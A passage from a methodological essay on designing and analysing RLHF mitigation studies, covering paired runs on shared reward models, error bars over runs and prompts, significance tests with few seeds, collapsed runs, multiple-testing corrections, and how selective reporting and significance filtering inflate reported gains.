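Both arms can also train against the same reward models. For each reward model, the team trains one policy with the mitigation and one without, and records the difference between the two scores. If a reward model shifts both scores by the same amount, the shift cancels in the difference. Only the policy variation remains, once for each policy, so each difference has a variance of $2 s_{\text{policy}}^2 = 2.88$. The number of pairs is

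$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2 s_{\text{policy}}^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{2.88 \times 7.85}{4} \approx 5.7,$$

or 6 pairs instead of 16 runs per arm. Correcting for the small sample raises this to 8 pairs, against 17 runs per arm without pairing. The paired study therefore trains 16 policies and 8 reward models, and the unpaired one trains 34 of each.

Colas and colleagues assume that runs are unpaired, which is reasonable for HalfCheetah, where two runs could share only a seed. The assumption is less reasonable when two runs share a reward model, because that model scores every response from both policies throughout training.

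The saving depends on a condition that may well fail: the mitigation must help by about the same amount whichever reward model the policy trains against. Mitigations exist to limit the damage from reward model errors, so a stronger KL penalty could help a great deal with a reward model that is easy to exploit and do nothing, or slow learning down, with a better one. If the true effect varies between reward models with standard deviation $s_{\text{effect}}$, the variance of each difference becomes

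$$s_{\text{effect}}^2 + 2 s_{\text{policy}}^2.$$

The normal formula then gives 8 pairs if $s_{\text{effect}}$ is 1 point and 14 if it is 2. At about 2.3 points, pairing no longer has an advantage over unpaired runs. A test on the differences remains valid in all these cases, because variation in the effect also widens the spread of the differences. But the team may plan for 6 pairs when it needs twice as many. Training two policies per arm on each reward model would let the team estimate $s_{\text{effect}}$ separately.

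Many studies train every policy in both arms against one reward model. The shift caused by that reward model is common to both arms, so it cancels in the comparison, and the result can look very precise. But the study then measures only how much the mitigation helps with that reward model, and no number of policy runs can show whether it would help with a different one.

Ensembles complicate pairing because the mitigation replaces the reward model. In a simplified model, an ensemble of five shifts the policy's score by the average of its members' shifts. Training the baseline against one member then cancels only a small part of the variation. Training five baselines, one against each member, cancels all of it because their average shift equals the ensemble's. Coste and colleagues compared the ensemble's policy with five baselines in this way. The five comparisons still count as one pair,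 and a second pair would need five new reward models.

### The case for a single large run

At the largest scales, all of these designs may require too much compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The paper's comparisons of training recipes used runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the whole project took more than 400,000. Comparing two recipes with 16 runs each, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, would have taken 512,000 GPU-hours.

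Cost is a good reason to do fewer runs, but it does not make one run more informative. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, used many repetitions in one part of their study and a single seed in another. In the first part, already trained language models played games against each other. A power analysis showed that the share of detectable differences levelled off at about 150 repetitions per pairing, and they used 300. In the more expensive part, a selection algorithm learned which model to play over 300 rounds with a single seed. Those rounds are not independent repetitions, because the algorithm's choices in each round depend on what it learned in earlier ones.

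Khatri and colleagues found a middle way. They repeated only their final recipe, ScaleRL, and used the spread of its runs as an error margin for everything else. For each run they fitted the share of held-out problems solved, $R_C$, as a function of the compute $C$:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve that starts at $R_0$ and levels off at $A$. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Across three independent runs, the fitted $A$ varied by at most ±0.015. The study treated two recipes as different in final performance only if their values of $A$ differed by more than 0.02.

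The 0.02 margin is useful but too narrow for comparing single runs. A variation of ±0.015 among three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.02 about 35% of the time. At the conventional 5% significance level, the threshold would be about 0.042 and the minimum detectable effect about 0.06.

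Some of their conclusions hold under the stricter threshold, and others become uncertain. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, a difference of about four standard errors. A larger batch raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. That exceeds their margin, but two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about 10% of the time. They also tested variants of ScaleRL that each lacked one component, and all the variants reached values of $A$ within 0.02 of each other. This rules out large individual effects on final performance, but they could have missed an effect of 0.03.

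The ScaleRL paper measured the spread between runs on its most stable recipe. The version it started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and runs with GSPO, an alternative loss function, diverged mid-training several times. Recipes like these probably vary more between runs than ScaleRL does, so a margin based on three ScaleRL runs is likely to be too small for them. A mitigation study that repeats only the mitigation runs has the same problem, because the baseline is more likely to collapse.

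#### Smooth curves

All the points on a learning curve come from one seed, so a close fit shows where that run is going but not where a run with another seed would have gone. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first half of the 100,000 GPU-hour run and predicted the second half closely. The three ScaleRL runs also followed their extrapolated curves closely, but they levelled off at different heights.

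The prediction also depended on the choice of formula. Fitted to the same points, a power law gave a final level of 1.0, meaning every problem solved, while the S-shaped curve gave 0.645. The S-shaped curve would also fail for overoptimization, because it can't model the fall in gold reward. The early rise in gold reward contains little information about where the peak will be.

A smooth trend across different settings is much better evidence, such as the ordered trade-off that Zheng and colleagues found across six levels of test strictness. If the setting made no difference, six independent runs would fall into the predicted order only once in 720 times. A mitigation study could do the same with one run at each of six KL coefficients. This design estimates the difference between the two extremes less precisely than three runs at each extreme would. If the effect is linear and the coefficients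 are evenly spaced, it does about as well as 1.4 runs at each extreme. However, it also shows the shape of the relationship.

#### Borrowed estimates and very large effects

A team could measure $s$ on a small model and use it to judge one large run per arm, although that value may be too high or too low for the large model. Even if it is right, the minimum detectable effect is still 7.9 points, as in the original example. If the large model's $s$ is 1.5 times as large, the minimum detectable effect is nearly 12 points.

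One run per arm can be enough when scores cluster around one value and the effect is far larger than the noise, as with the 32-bit arithmetic. RLHF scores don't always cluster this way, because runs sometimes collapse. Suppose a quarter of runs collapse in both arms and the mitigation does nothing. In 19% of studies with one run per arm, the baseline run collapses and the mitigation run does not, so the mitigation appears to produce an enormous gain. A large gap between two runs is convincing only if the team has separate evidence that the baseline rarely collapses.

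The most defensible use of a large run is to check a result already established on a smaller model. Suppose 16 small runs per arm showed a gain of 2 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points on both models. If the gain carries over unchanged, one large run per arm will show a difference between −3.7 and 7.7 points 95% of the time. A difference outside that range would be a reason to doubt that the mitigation works the same way on the large model, but a difference inside it would leave open whether the mitigation works on that model at all.

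## Comparing the arms and reporting the result

The analysis has to use the number of training runs as its sample size, even though a team has scores for hundreds of prompts per policy, often at several checkpoints and on several tasks. The claim is about what happens when someone trains with the mitigation, and a thousand prompts scored on one policy all come from a single training run.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a case in which counting test items instead of seeds gave the wrong answer. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four amounts of data with a single seed, and the error score on 1,000 test items fell from 0.049 to 0.035. Going from 2,000 to 2,348 training examples changed the score by −0.010, and the interval calculated over test items excluded zero (−0.020 to −0.001). When they retrained at all four sizes with three new seeds,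 the average score was between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every size. The interval had accounted for variation between test items but not between seeds.

If a team trains several policies on each reward model, the unit of analysis becomes the reward model rather than the policy. The team should average the results of policies that share a reward model and compare those averages. Mao and colleagues similarly averaged results from many checkpoints within each seed before comparing the seeds.

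### Two error bars

Suppose a judge prefers a policy's responses on 60% of 500 prompts. The standard error of that win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. It describes how much this policy's score would change with 500 other prompts of the same kind. It contains no information about retraining, which needs a second error bar calculated from the scores of separate runs.

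Either evaluation error or variation between training seeds can be the larger source of noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the benchmark's sampling error was ±3.4 points, and scores from three training seeds had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If the ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, less than half the seed standard deviation. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which trained soft prompts for vision-language models, found a wider gap. Re-evaluating a fixed checkpoint gave standard deviations of at most 5% of the mean score, while retraining gave 12 to 43%.

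*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) is a counterexample. Three training runs differed by a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and repeated evaluations of fixed checkpoints by 0.2 to 1.2. (With three runs, though, an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with a true value of nearly 2 points.)

#### Getting the evaluation error bar right

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The formula above then applies to win-or-lose scores if the questions are independent, which they often are not. In the reading test DROP, 9,622 questions refer to only 588 passages, and the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

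RLHF evaluations have the same problem when the policy answers each prompt several times. With 500 prompts, four responses to each and a 50% win rate, treating the 2,000 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The correct figure is 1.6 if the chance of winning is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100% across prompts, as in Miller's example. Averaging the four results for each prompt and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages corrects the error. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behavior and can make the differences between prompts larger.

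When two policies answer the same prompts, the analysis should use the difference on each prompt, so that the noise they share cancels:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two policies' scores on the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two policies near 60% on 500 prompts, that is 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 if the two sets of scores are treated as independent.

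These formulas assume that the average is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the resulting intervals are usually far too narrow for small benchmarks, and advises against using them with fewer than a few hundred examples. Five hundred prompts should be enough, but a set of 50 hand-written ones is too small.

#### What each error bar leaves out

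Better evaluation can make a comparison of two single runs look decisive. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs start from the same checkpoint and attempt the same 500 programming problems. An unpaired analysis shows no meaningful difference. The difference is 1.7 standard errors when the problems are paired, and 3.5 when the results are also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. This is strong evidence that one run produced better models than the other, but repeating both runs could reverse the order.

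If all the policies answer the same 500 prompts, an analysis of run scores captures variation from retraining and response sampling but not from the choice of prompts, as Wang points out for studies that vary only the seed. A mitigation that helps with only some kinds of prompt could show a different gain on another 500 prompts.

To account for variation across both runs and prompts, the team can average each prompt's scores over the runs in each arm, calculate the standard error of the differences between the arms across prompts, and add its square to the square of the run-level standard error. The sum is slightly too large because both terms include some of the same sampling noise. With several thousand prompts, the prompt-level term is small.

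### Six runs, four analyses

In this hypothetical study, three baseline runs have win rates of 58, 60 and 62%, and three runs with the mitigation have 60, 62 and 64%. Each run has its own reward model, and the team used enough prompts to ignore evaluation noise. The means are 60 and 62, and both arms have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the difference of 2 points has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{3} + \frac{2^2}{3}} \approx 1.63 \text{ points}.$$

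With the t-test multiplier of 2.78, the 95% interval is $2 \pm 4.5$, or about −2.5 to 6.5 points. The data are compatible with a mitigation that does moderate harm and with one that more than triples the observed gain. Other analyses of the same six numbers give different results:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | −2.5 to 6.5 points; p = 0.29 |
| Paired t-test, for one possible pairing | −3.0 to 7.0 points |
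| Bootstrap | −0.7 to 4.7 points |
| Exact permutation test | p = 0.50 |

#### Welch's t-test

The two spreads are equal in this example, so Welch's test agrees with the ordinary t-test. *PRIOR* (2026) reports a comparison with unequal spreads. It compares GRPO training of a vision-language model from two starting points, with three runs from each. Mean accuracy was 69.58% from one starting point, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and 67.47% from the other, with a standard deviation of 1.08 points.

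The difference of 2.11 points has a standard error of 0.63 in both tests. The ordinary t-test pools the two spreads, uses a multiplier of 2.78 and gives p = 0.03. Welch's test accounts for nearly all the uncertainty coming from the three runs of one arm, which raises the multiplier to about 4.1 and p to about 0.07. Welch's test is the better default because a mitigation that stabilizes training would produce this kind of unequal spread.

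It still assumes roughly normal scores. When Colas and colleagues simulated skewed scores, its false positive rate was sometimes about 10% instead of 5%, even with many runs. They suggest using a 1% threshold when in doubt. In the six-run example, that would raise the smallest significant difference from 4.5 to 7.5 points.

Three runs per arm can be enough when the effect is far larger than the spread between runs. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) based their main results about a new language model design on single pretraining runs. They then repeated one small configuration with three seeds per arm, and one-sided Welch tests gave p-values below 0.005.

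#### The paired test

If both arms share reward models, the team can analyze the difference within each pair. If the pairs are 58 and 60, 60 and 64, and 62 and 62, the differences are 2, 4 and 0, with a standard error of 1.15 points, compared with 1.63 in the unpaired analysis. But three differences leave only two degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier to 4.30 and makes the interval slightly wider than the unpaired one. With more pairs or a stronger correlation, pairing would give a narrower interval.

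The team has to choose the pairing before it sees the scores. If it sorted both arms from worst to best and paired them in that order, all three differences would be exactly 2 points and the standard error would be zero, so the result would look certain in a paired test.

#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap interval for the six runs is only 59% as wide as Welch's. Resampling three values with replacement understates the population's spread by a factor of $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82. The bootstrap also doesn't widen the interval, as the t-test does, to allow for the standard deviation being estimated. Drawing more resamples fixes neither problem.

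For paired runs, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends resampling whole pairs. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, sensibly used t intervals on the differences between matched runs as its main analysis and a bootstrap over the pairs as a cross-check.

#### The permutation test

A permutation test asks how often a random relabeling of the runs would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Six runs can form two groups of three in

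$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

ways. In the example, 10 of the 20 give a difference of at least 2 points in one direction or the other, so p = 0.50. Even if every run with the mitigation had beaten every baseline run, the observed split and its mirror image would both count, and p would be 2/20 = 0.10. With three runs per arm an exact two-sided test can therefore never reach the 5% level. With four per arm the minimum is 2/70, or 0.03.

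The paired version of the permutation test, which Mao and colleagues used, flips the sign of each pair's difference. With three pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, and getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because of high false positive rates. Their implementation was probably at fault, because in their simulations the test rejected the null hypothesis even with two runs per arm, where the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 0.33. If the arms have identical distributions under the null hypothesis, an exact test keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level, though it has low power with few runs.

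### Peaks, endpoints and equal KL

All of these tests take one number per run, so the team has to decide before looking at the gold reward curves how to reduce each one to a number.

The final gold reward is the simplest measure, and it includes every run. The peak gold reward shows what ideal early stopping would achieve. A mitigation can prevent the later decline without changing the peak, so it is useful to report both. Mao and colleagues make a similar distinction by counting how many runs ever reached a target score and how many still had it at the last step.

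Peak scores need more care, because the highest of several noisy measurements is biased upwards. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 2.2 points, the highest score will be about 3.4 points too high on average. The bias is smaller if all checkpoints answer the same prompts, because they share part of the error. Both arms should have the same number of checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another removes the bias from noisy scoring.

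The team should also find each run's peak before averaging. If one run scores 58%, 66% and 60% at three checkpoints and another scores 66%, 60% and 54%, both peak at 66%, but their average curve peaks at 63%. A mitigation that made all runs peak at the same checkpoint would raise the peak of the average curve without improving any run.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) averages the last few checkpoints of each run to smooth out short-term fluctuations, then calculates the spread between seeds. This works for RLHF if both arms use checkpoints from the same training steps. When repeated runs would take too much compute, the paper estimates noise from the spread among one run's final checkpoints. This estimate works poorly for overoptimization because the gold reward may be falling steadily across those checkpoints, and the spread would include that trend.

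#### Equal KL

To compare arms at equal KL divergence, the team chooses a KL value beforehand, for example the one at which the baseline peaked in a pilot. It then estimates each run's gold reward at that value by interpolating between checkpoints. A run with a gold reward of 1.1 at a KL of 80 and 0.9 at a KL of 120 gets about 1.0 at a KL of 100. This again gives one number per run, so Welch's test applies.

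Some runs may never reach the chosen KL, as in the plots of Wolf and colleagues. Suppose all eight baseline runs reach a KL of 100 but only three of eight runs with a stronger penalty do. Those three probably had the reward models that were easiest to exploit, so the comparison would make the penalty look worse than it is. Choosing a lower KL that every run passes avoids this problem. Otherwise, the team should report how many runs reached the chosen KL and also show a comparison after equal training.

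Testing at many KL values and reporting the best one inflates the false positive rate. Colas and colleagues propose a rule for whole learning curves that also works here. The team decides beforehand what share of the comparisons must be significant, and multiplies the significance level by that share. If at least five of ten KL values must show a significant difference and the overall level is 5%, each test uses a level of 2.5%. The probability of meeting the requirement by chance is then at most 5%, even though neighboring points on a curve are correlated.

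### Collapsed runs

The three runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The lowest-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. It seems to have failed in a distinct way, and reporting only the average would hide this.

A mitigation study should therefore define collapse in advance, for example as a final gold reward below that of the starting policy, and count it separately. A team that sees no collapses can still put an upper bound on the collapse rate. If the true rate is $q$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

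$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a collapse | Upper bound on the collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. Mao and colleagues use two-sided intervals, which give a bound of 37% for eight runs instead of 31%.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would distribute the observed collapses at least this unevenly between the arms. With ten runs per arm and no collapses under the mitigation, four baseline collapses give p = 0.09 and five give p = 0.03. If the arms share reward models, only the pairs in which exactly one run collapsed are informative, and at least six of them must favor the same arm for p < 0.05.

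A team may also want to compare only the runs that did not collapse. This shows how good a successful run is, but it is not a fair estimate of the mitigation's effect. If the mitigation prevents collapse in runs with poor reward models, those runs count toward its average, while the matching baseline runs collapsed and were excluded. The report therefore also needs the average over all runs.

### Several tasks

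Scoring a policy on five sets of prompts gives five related scores from a single run. If the claim is about general quality, the simplest analysis is to average the five scores within each run and do a single test. *PRIOR* pools the questions from its five benchmarks, which gives the larger benchmarks more weight; averaging the five accuracies would weight them equally. The team has to choose the weights beforehand.

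If the paper makes a claim about each task, the tests need a correction. Five independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 23% of the time, and ten do so 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tasks, each test uses the 1% level, and the six-run example would again need a difference of 7.5 points.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and misses fewer effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose three tasks give p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so only the first result is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two are significant.

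The correction can change many conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, reanalyzed a public comparison of many models. After correction, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant. The analysis accounted only for evaluation noise.

A correction for multiple testing has to count every comparison that could have supported the claim. Mao and colleagues corrected 290 tests, both within seven groups and all together, but they say they chose the analyses after inspecting the results, and no correction accounts for choices made that way.

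### What to report

The checklist of the NeurIPS conference, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, asks authors to state what their error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. For a mitigation study, the report should contain:

- What varied between runs: the policy seed only, or also the reward model, the preference data and the starting policy.
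- The number of runs in each arm, and the number of reward models if it is different.
- Every run's score. With fewer than ten runs, Colas and colleagues recommend plotting every learning curve as well as the average.
- The interval for the difference between the arms, with its type and the unit it is based on. Whether two separate error bars overlap is a poor substitute for this interval.
- Failures: how the team defined a collapse, how many runs in each arm collapsed or crashed, and whether the averages include them.

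The type of interval matters more with few runs. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that a bar of one standard error on each side covers the true value only about 68% of the time, and suggests mentally doubling it. Doubling gives about 95% coverage in large samples. With three runs, however, one standard error on each side covers the true value 58% of the time, and two cover it 82% of the time. A 95% interval for three runs needs 4.3 standard errors on each side.

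A complete report of the six-run example can be this short: "We ran each arm three times on one preference dataset, with a new reward model and policy seed for each run. Win rates were 58, 60 and 62% for the baseline and 60, 62 and 64% with the mitigation. The difference in means was 2.0 points (95% Welch interval over runs, −2.5 to 6.5). No run collapsed."

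## How selective reporting turns noise into gains

Selective reporting means choosing what to publish after seeing the results. If the team in the six-run example had trained ten policies with the mitigation and published only the best three, its arithmetic would still be correct but the comparison would be biased. Reporting three runs per arm is therefore informative only if the team did no others. Selective reporting does not require intent to deceive, because a mitigation study involves many choices that look harmless one at a time.

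### Where a team can choose

| Choice | Selection on the reported result | A safer way |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Publishing the best of several runs | Publishing all of them |
| Checkpoint | Taking the highest score on the test prompts | Fixing the training step, or choosing on other prompts |
| KL coefficient | Taking the value with the best test score | Choosing on other prompts, then training again with new seeds |
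| Task | Leaving out datasets that show no gain | Naming the datasets beforehand |
| Judge | Keeping the judge that favors the mitigation | Naming the judge beforehand, or reporting every judge used |
| Baseline effort | Tuning only the mitigation | Giving both arms the same number of trials |
| Publication | Writing up only the gains | Publishing either way |

Selection is a normal part of machine learning, and it does little harm when the data used for choosing play no part in the final result. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI project that Huang and colleagues later reproduced, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noticed that the order of the data and the initial values of the head affected their reward models. They therefore trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the one that did best on the development part of the validation set.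 They also set aside 1,913 Reddit posts for choosing models and excluded those posts from the paper's evaluations.

The policies in that paper were trained with the best of several reward models, so their scores don't represent a typical single run. This is a legitimate procedure, and others can repeat it because the paper describes it. The selection probably had little effect on the results. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the accuracy of the largest reward models on Reddit posts had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across seeds, so the best of ten would be about 0.6 points more accurate than average. The original paper's main result was a far larger difference. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

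The same practice would bias a mitigation study if only one arm benefited from it, and held-out prompts alone would not fix this. Suppose a mitigation has no effect and the usual seed standard deviation of 2 points, and a team scores five runs on 500 prompts, with an independent error of 2.2 points in each score. The best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points above the arm's true average. If the team rescores the winning policy on 500 new prompts, the excess falls to about 1.6 points, because the new prompts remove the luck in the scoring. The remaining excess is a real advantage of that policy, but it comes from a lucky training run, so the team has to train the chosen configuration again with new seeds to remove it.

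### What the best run adds

The size of this bias depends on how many runs the team can choose from. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the highest of $n$ independent runs exceeds the arm's average by an expected

$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The factor $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the density for one of the runs landing at $z$ and the other $n-1$ landing below it.

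| Runs to choose from | Excess of the best run | With $s$ = 2 points | With $s$ = 3.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 $s$ | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 $s$ | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 $s$ | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 $s$ | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 $s$ | 3.7 | 6.3 |

A team that reports the best of five runs of a useless mitigation will on average claim a gain of 2.3 points, slightly more than the 2-point gain in the original example (62% against 60%). If the baseline has a single run, the mitigation will score higher in five cases out of six, because all six runs are equally likely to be the best and five of them use the mitigation. TheDEFAULT chance of a gain of at least 2 points is 55%, compared with 24% when both arms have one run.

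Much milder selective reporting also inflates gains. Suppose a team trains one policy per arm and reruns the mitigation only if it loses to the baseline, perhaps because it suspects a bug. The team then reports the second run whatever the score. This adds about 0.6 points to the average reported gain of a useless mitigation and raises the chance of reporting a gain of at least 2 points from 24% to 30%.

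Uneven tuning has the same effect. If a team tries the mitigation at five KL coefficients and the baseline only at its default, the best of the five will be ahead by 2.3 points on average even if the coefficient makes no difference. If the coefficient does matter, the gain combines the benefit of tuning with the luck of the seed.

Choosing among tasks, judges and checkpoints requires no extra training, but the results are correlated because they come from the same policies. If each pair of ten results has a correlation of $\rho$, the expected excess of the best result over the average shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations, which is nearly as much as choosing among five independent runs would give.

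Significance tests don't protect against selective reporting. If a team runs ten independent two-sided tests at the 5% level on mitigations that have no effect, it has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. That figure includes false losses as well as false gains, and the chance of at least one false gain is 22%. Readers cannot correct for tests that the team left out of the paper.

Reporting the best of five runs for both arms removes the bias if their scores are equally spread out. If the baseline has a standard deviation of 2 points and the mitigation 3.4, the mitigation gains 1.6 points from its greater variability alone. The opposite error is more likely for a mitigation that stabilizes training. If a quarter of baseline runs collapse, the best of five will still be a successful run 99.9% of the time, so comparing best runs would hide the benefit of preventing collapses.

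These figures all assume normally distributed scores. A rare lucky run makes the excess larger, as in Mao and colleagues' random-reward experiment, where one run out of 16 accounted for nearly all of the gain.

### Why significant gains are too large

Publishing or remembering only the significant results can inflate a gain, even if every team does only one test and reports all its runs.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two measures of the distortion from reporting only significant results. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S error rate is the share of significant estimates that have the wrong sign. Both depend on the size of the true effect relative to the standard error.

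If the true effect equals one standard error, estimates vary around 1 (in units of the standard error) but have to exceed 1.96 to be significant. An estimate does so only when it lands at least 0.96 above its average, which happens 16.8% of the time. Another 0.2% of estimates are significant in the wrong direction, which gives a power of 17%. Leaving those few aside, the average significant estimate is

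$$1 + \frac{\varphi(0.96)}{1 - \Phi(0.96)} = 1 + \frac{0.252}{0.169} \approx 2.5,$$

or two and a half times the true effect. No significant estimate can be close to the truth in this case, since the smallest is nearly twice too large.

The table shows the calculation for a mitigation with a true gain of 2 points, assuming the seed standard deviation is known to be 2 points.

| Runs per arm | Standard error | Power | Average significant estimate |
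|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 11% | 6.9 points |
| 2 | 2.0 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 29% | 3.7 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 52% | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 81% | 2.2 |

At 80% power the exaggeration is only 12%. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes serious below 50% power, and sign errors become frequent below 10%.

Their main example applies these calculations to someone else's survey of 2,972 people. In that survey, the most attractive parents had girls 56% of the time and other parents 48%, a difference of 8 points with a standard error of 3.3. Other research suggested that the true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. The assumed effect has to come from outside the study, because the study's own estimate is what the calculation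 is meant to check.

Someone judging an RLHF mitigation could compare its reported gain with the gains found in well-powered studies of similar mitigations. If several such studies had found gains of about 2 points, a significant 7-point gain from one run per arm would be what an ordinary mitigation produces in a lucky run.

Exaggerated gains also lead later studies to use too few runs. A team that reads of a 5-point gain and uses it in the power formula will plan three runs per arm. If the true gain is 2 points, the team needs 16 runs per arm, and with three it has a 12% chance of detecting the gain, according to simulations by Colas and colleagues. It may then conclude that the mitigation doesn't replicate, which would be as poorly supported as the original claim.

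Gelman, one of the method's inventors, writes in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016) that he would not typically use these tools himself, because he does not want to summarize results by statistical significance. This surprised Lakens (2025), who notes in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that the 2014 article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. The disagreement matters little here, because readers who see only statistically significant results have to allow for the exaggeration this filtering causes, regardless of the best way to analyze a single study.

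### Evidence from language models

Direct evidence of selective reporting is hard to obtain because the unreported results are missing. What researchers can do is measure published models again.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, did this for models trained with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They ran every model on the same software and hardware and averaged each model's score over ten evaluations on AIME'24, a 30-question competition. The four models in the table all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 28.7%.

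| Model | Reported score | Score on re-evaluation | Remaining gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 1.0 points |
| FastCuRL | 43.1% | 36.3% | 7.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 8.3 |
| II-Thought | 34.2% | 32.0% | 3.3 |

All four scores fell, OpenRS3's by 17 points. Its remaining gain of 1.0 points has a standard error of about 2.1, so its score is statistically indistinguishable from that of the model it started from. DeepScaleR's gain is about three standard errors and looks real, though these standard errors include only the variation between repeated evaluations of finished models, not between training runs.

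Chance cannot explain the 17-point difference. Single evaluations of OpenRS3 had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so a score of 46.7% would occur by chance about once in 10,000 evaluations. The original evaluation must have differed in some systematic way. Hochlehnert and colleagues show that this can easily happen. Changing only the sampling temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and one model scored 22.2% in one evaluation program and 17.7% in another. Nobody outside the project can tell from the scores whether the original developers tried several set-ups and kept the most favorable, or used one that happened to be favorable.

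Comparing two years of the competition gives better evidence of selection. LIMR, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 30.7% on AIME'24, 10 points above its starting model. On AIME'25 it scored 7.8%, slightly below the starting model's 8.7%. Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on the older test and 0.1 on the newer one. Repeatedly keeping whatever scores well on one set of 30 questions would produce this pattern, but so would training data that resemble the older questions. Other gains carried over to the newer test, including those of most models fine-tuned on worked solutions.

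Baselines, by contrast, can be scored too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including one that reported a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards. In most, the starting model's reported score was well below the figure in its developer's release or in standardized evaluations. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when properly evaluated. Underrating a baseline inflates the reported gain just as overrating a mitigation does, and it is harder to notice because readers look mainly at the new method's score. The analysis is not fully independent of the re-evaluation above, which supplied some of its reference scores and has Prabhu as a co-author. Some reference scores also came from prompts that included worked examples, which the papers' own evaluations might not have used.

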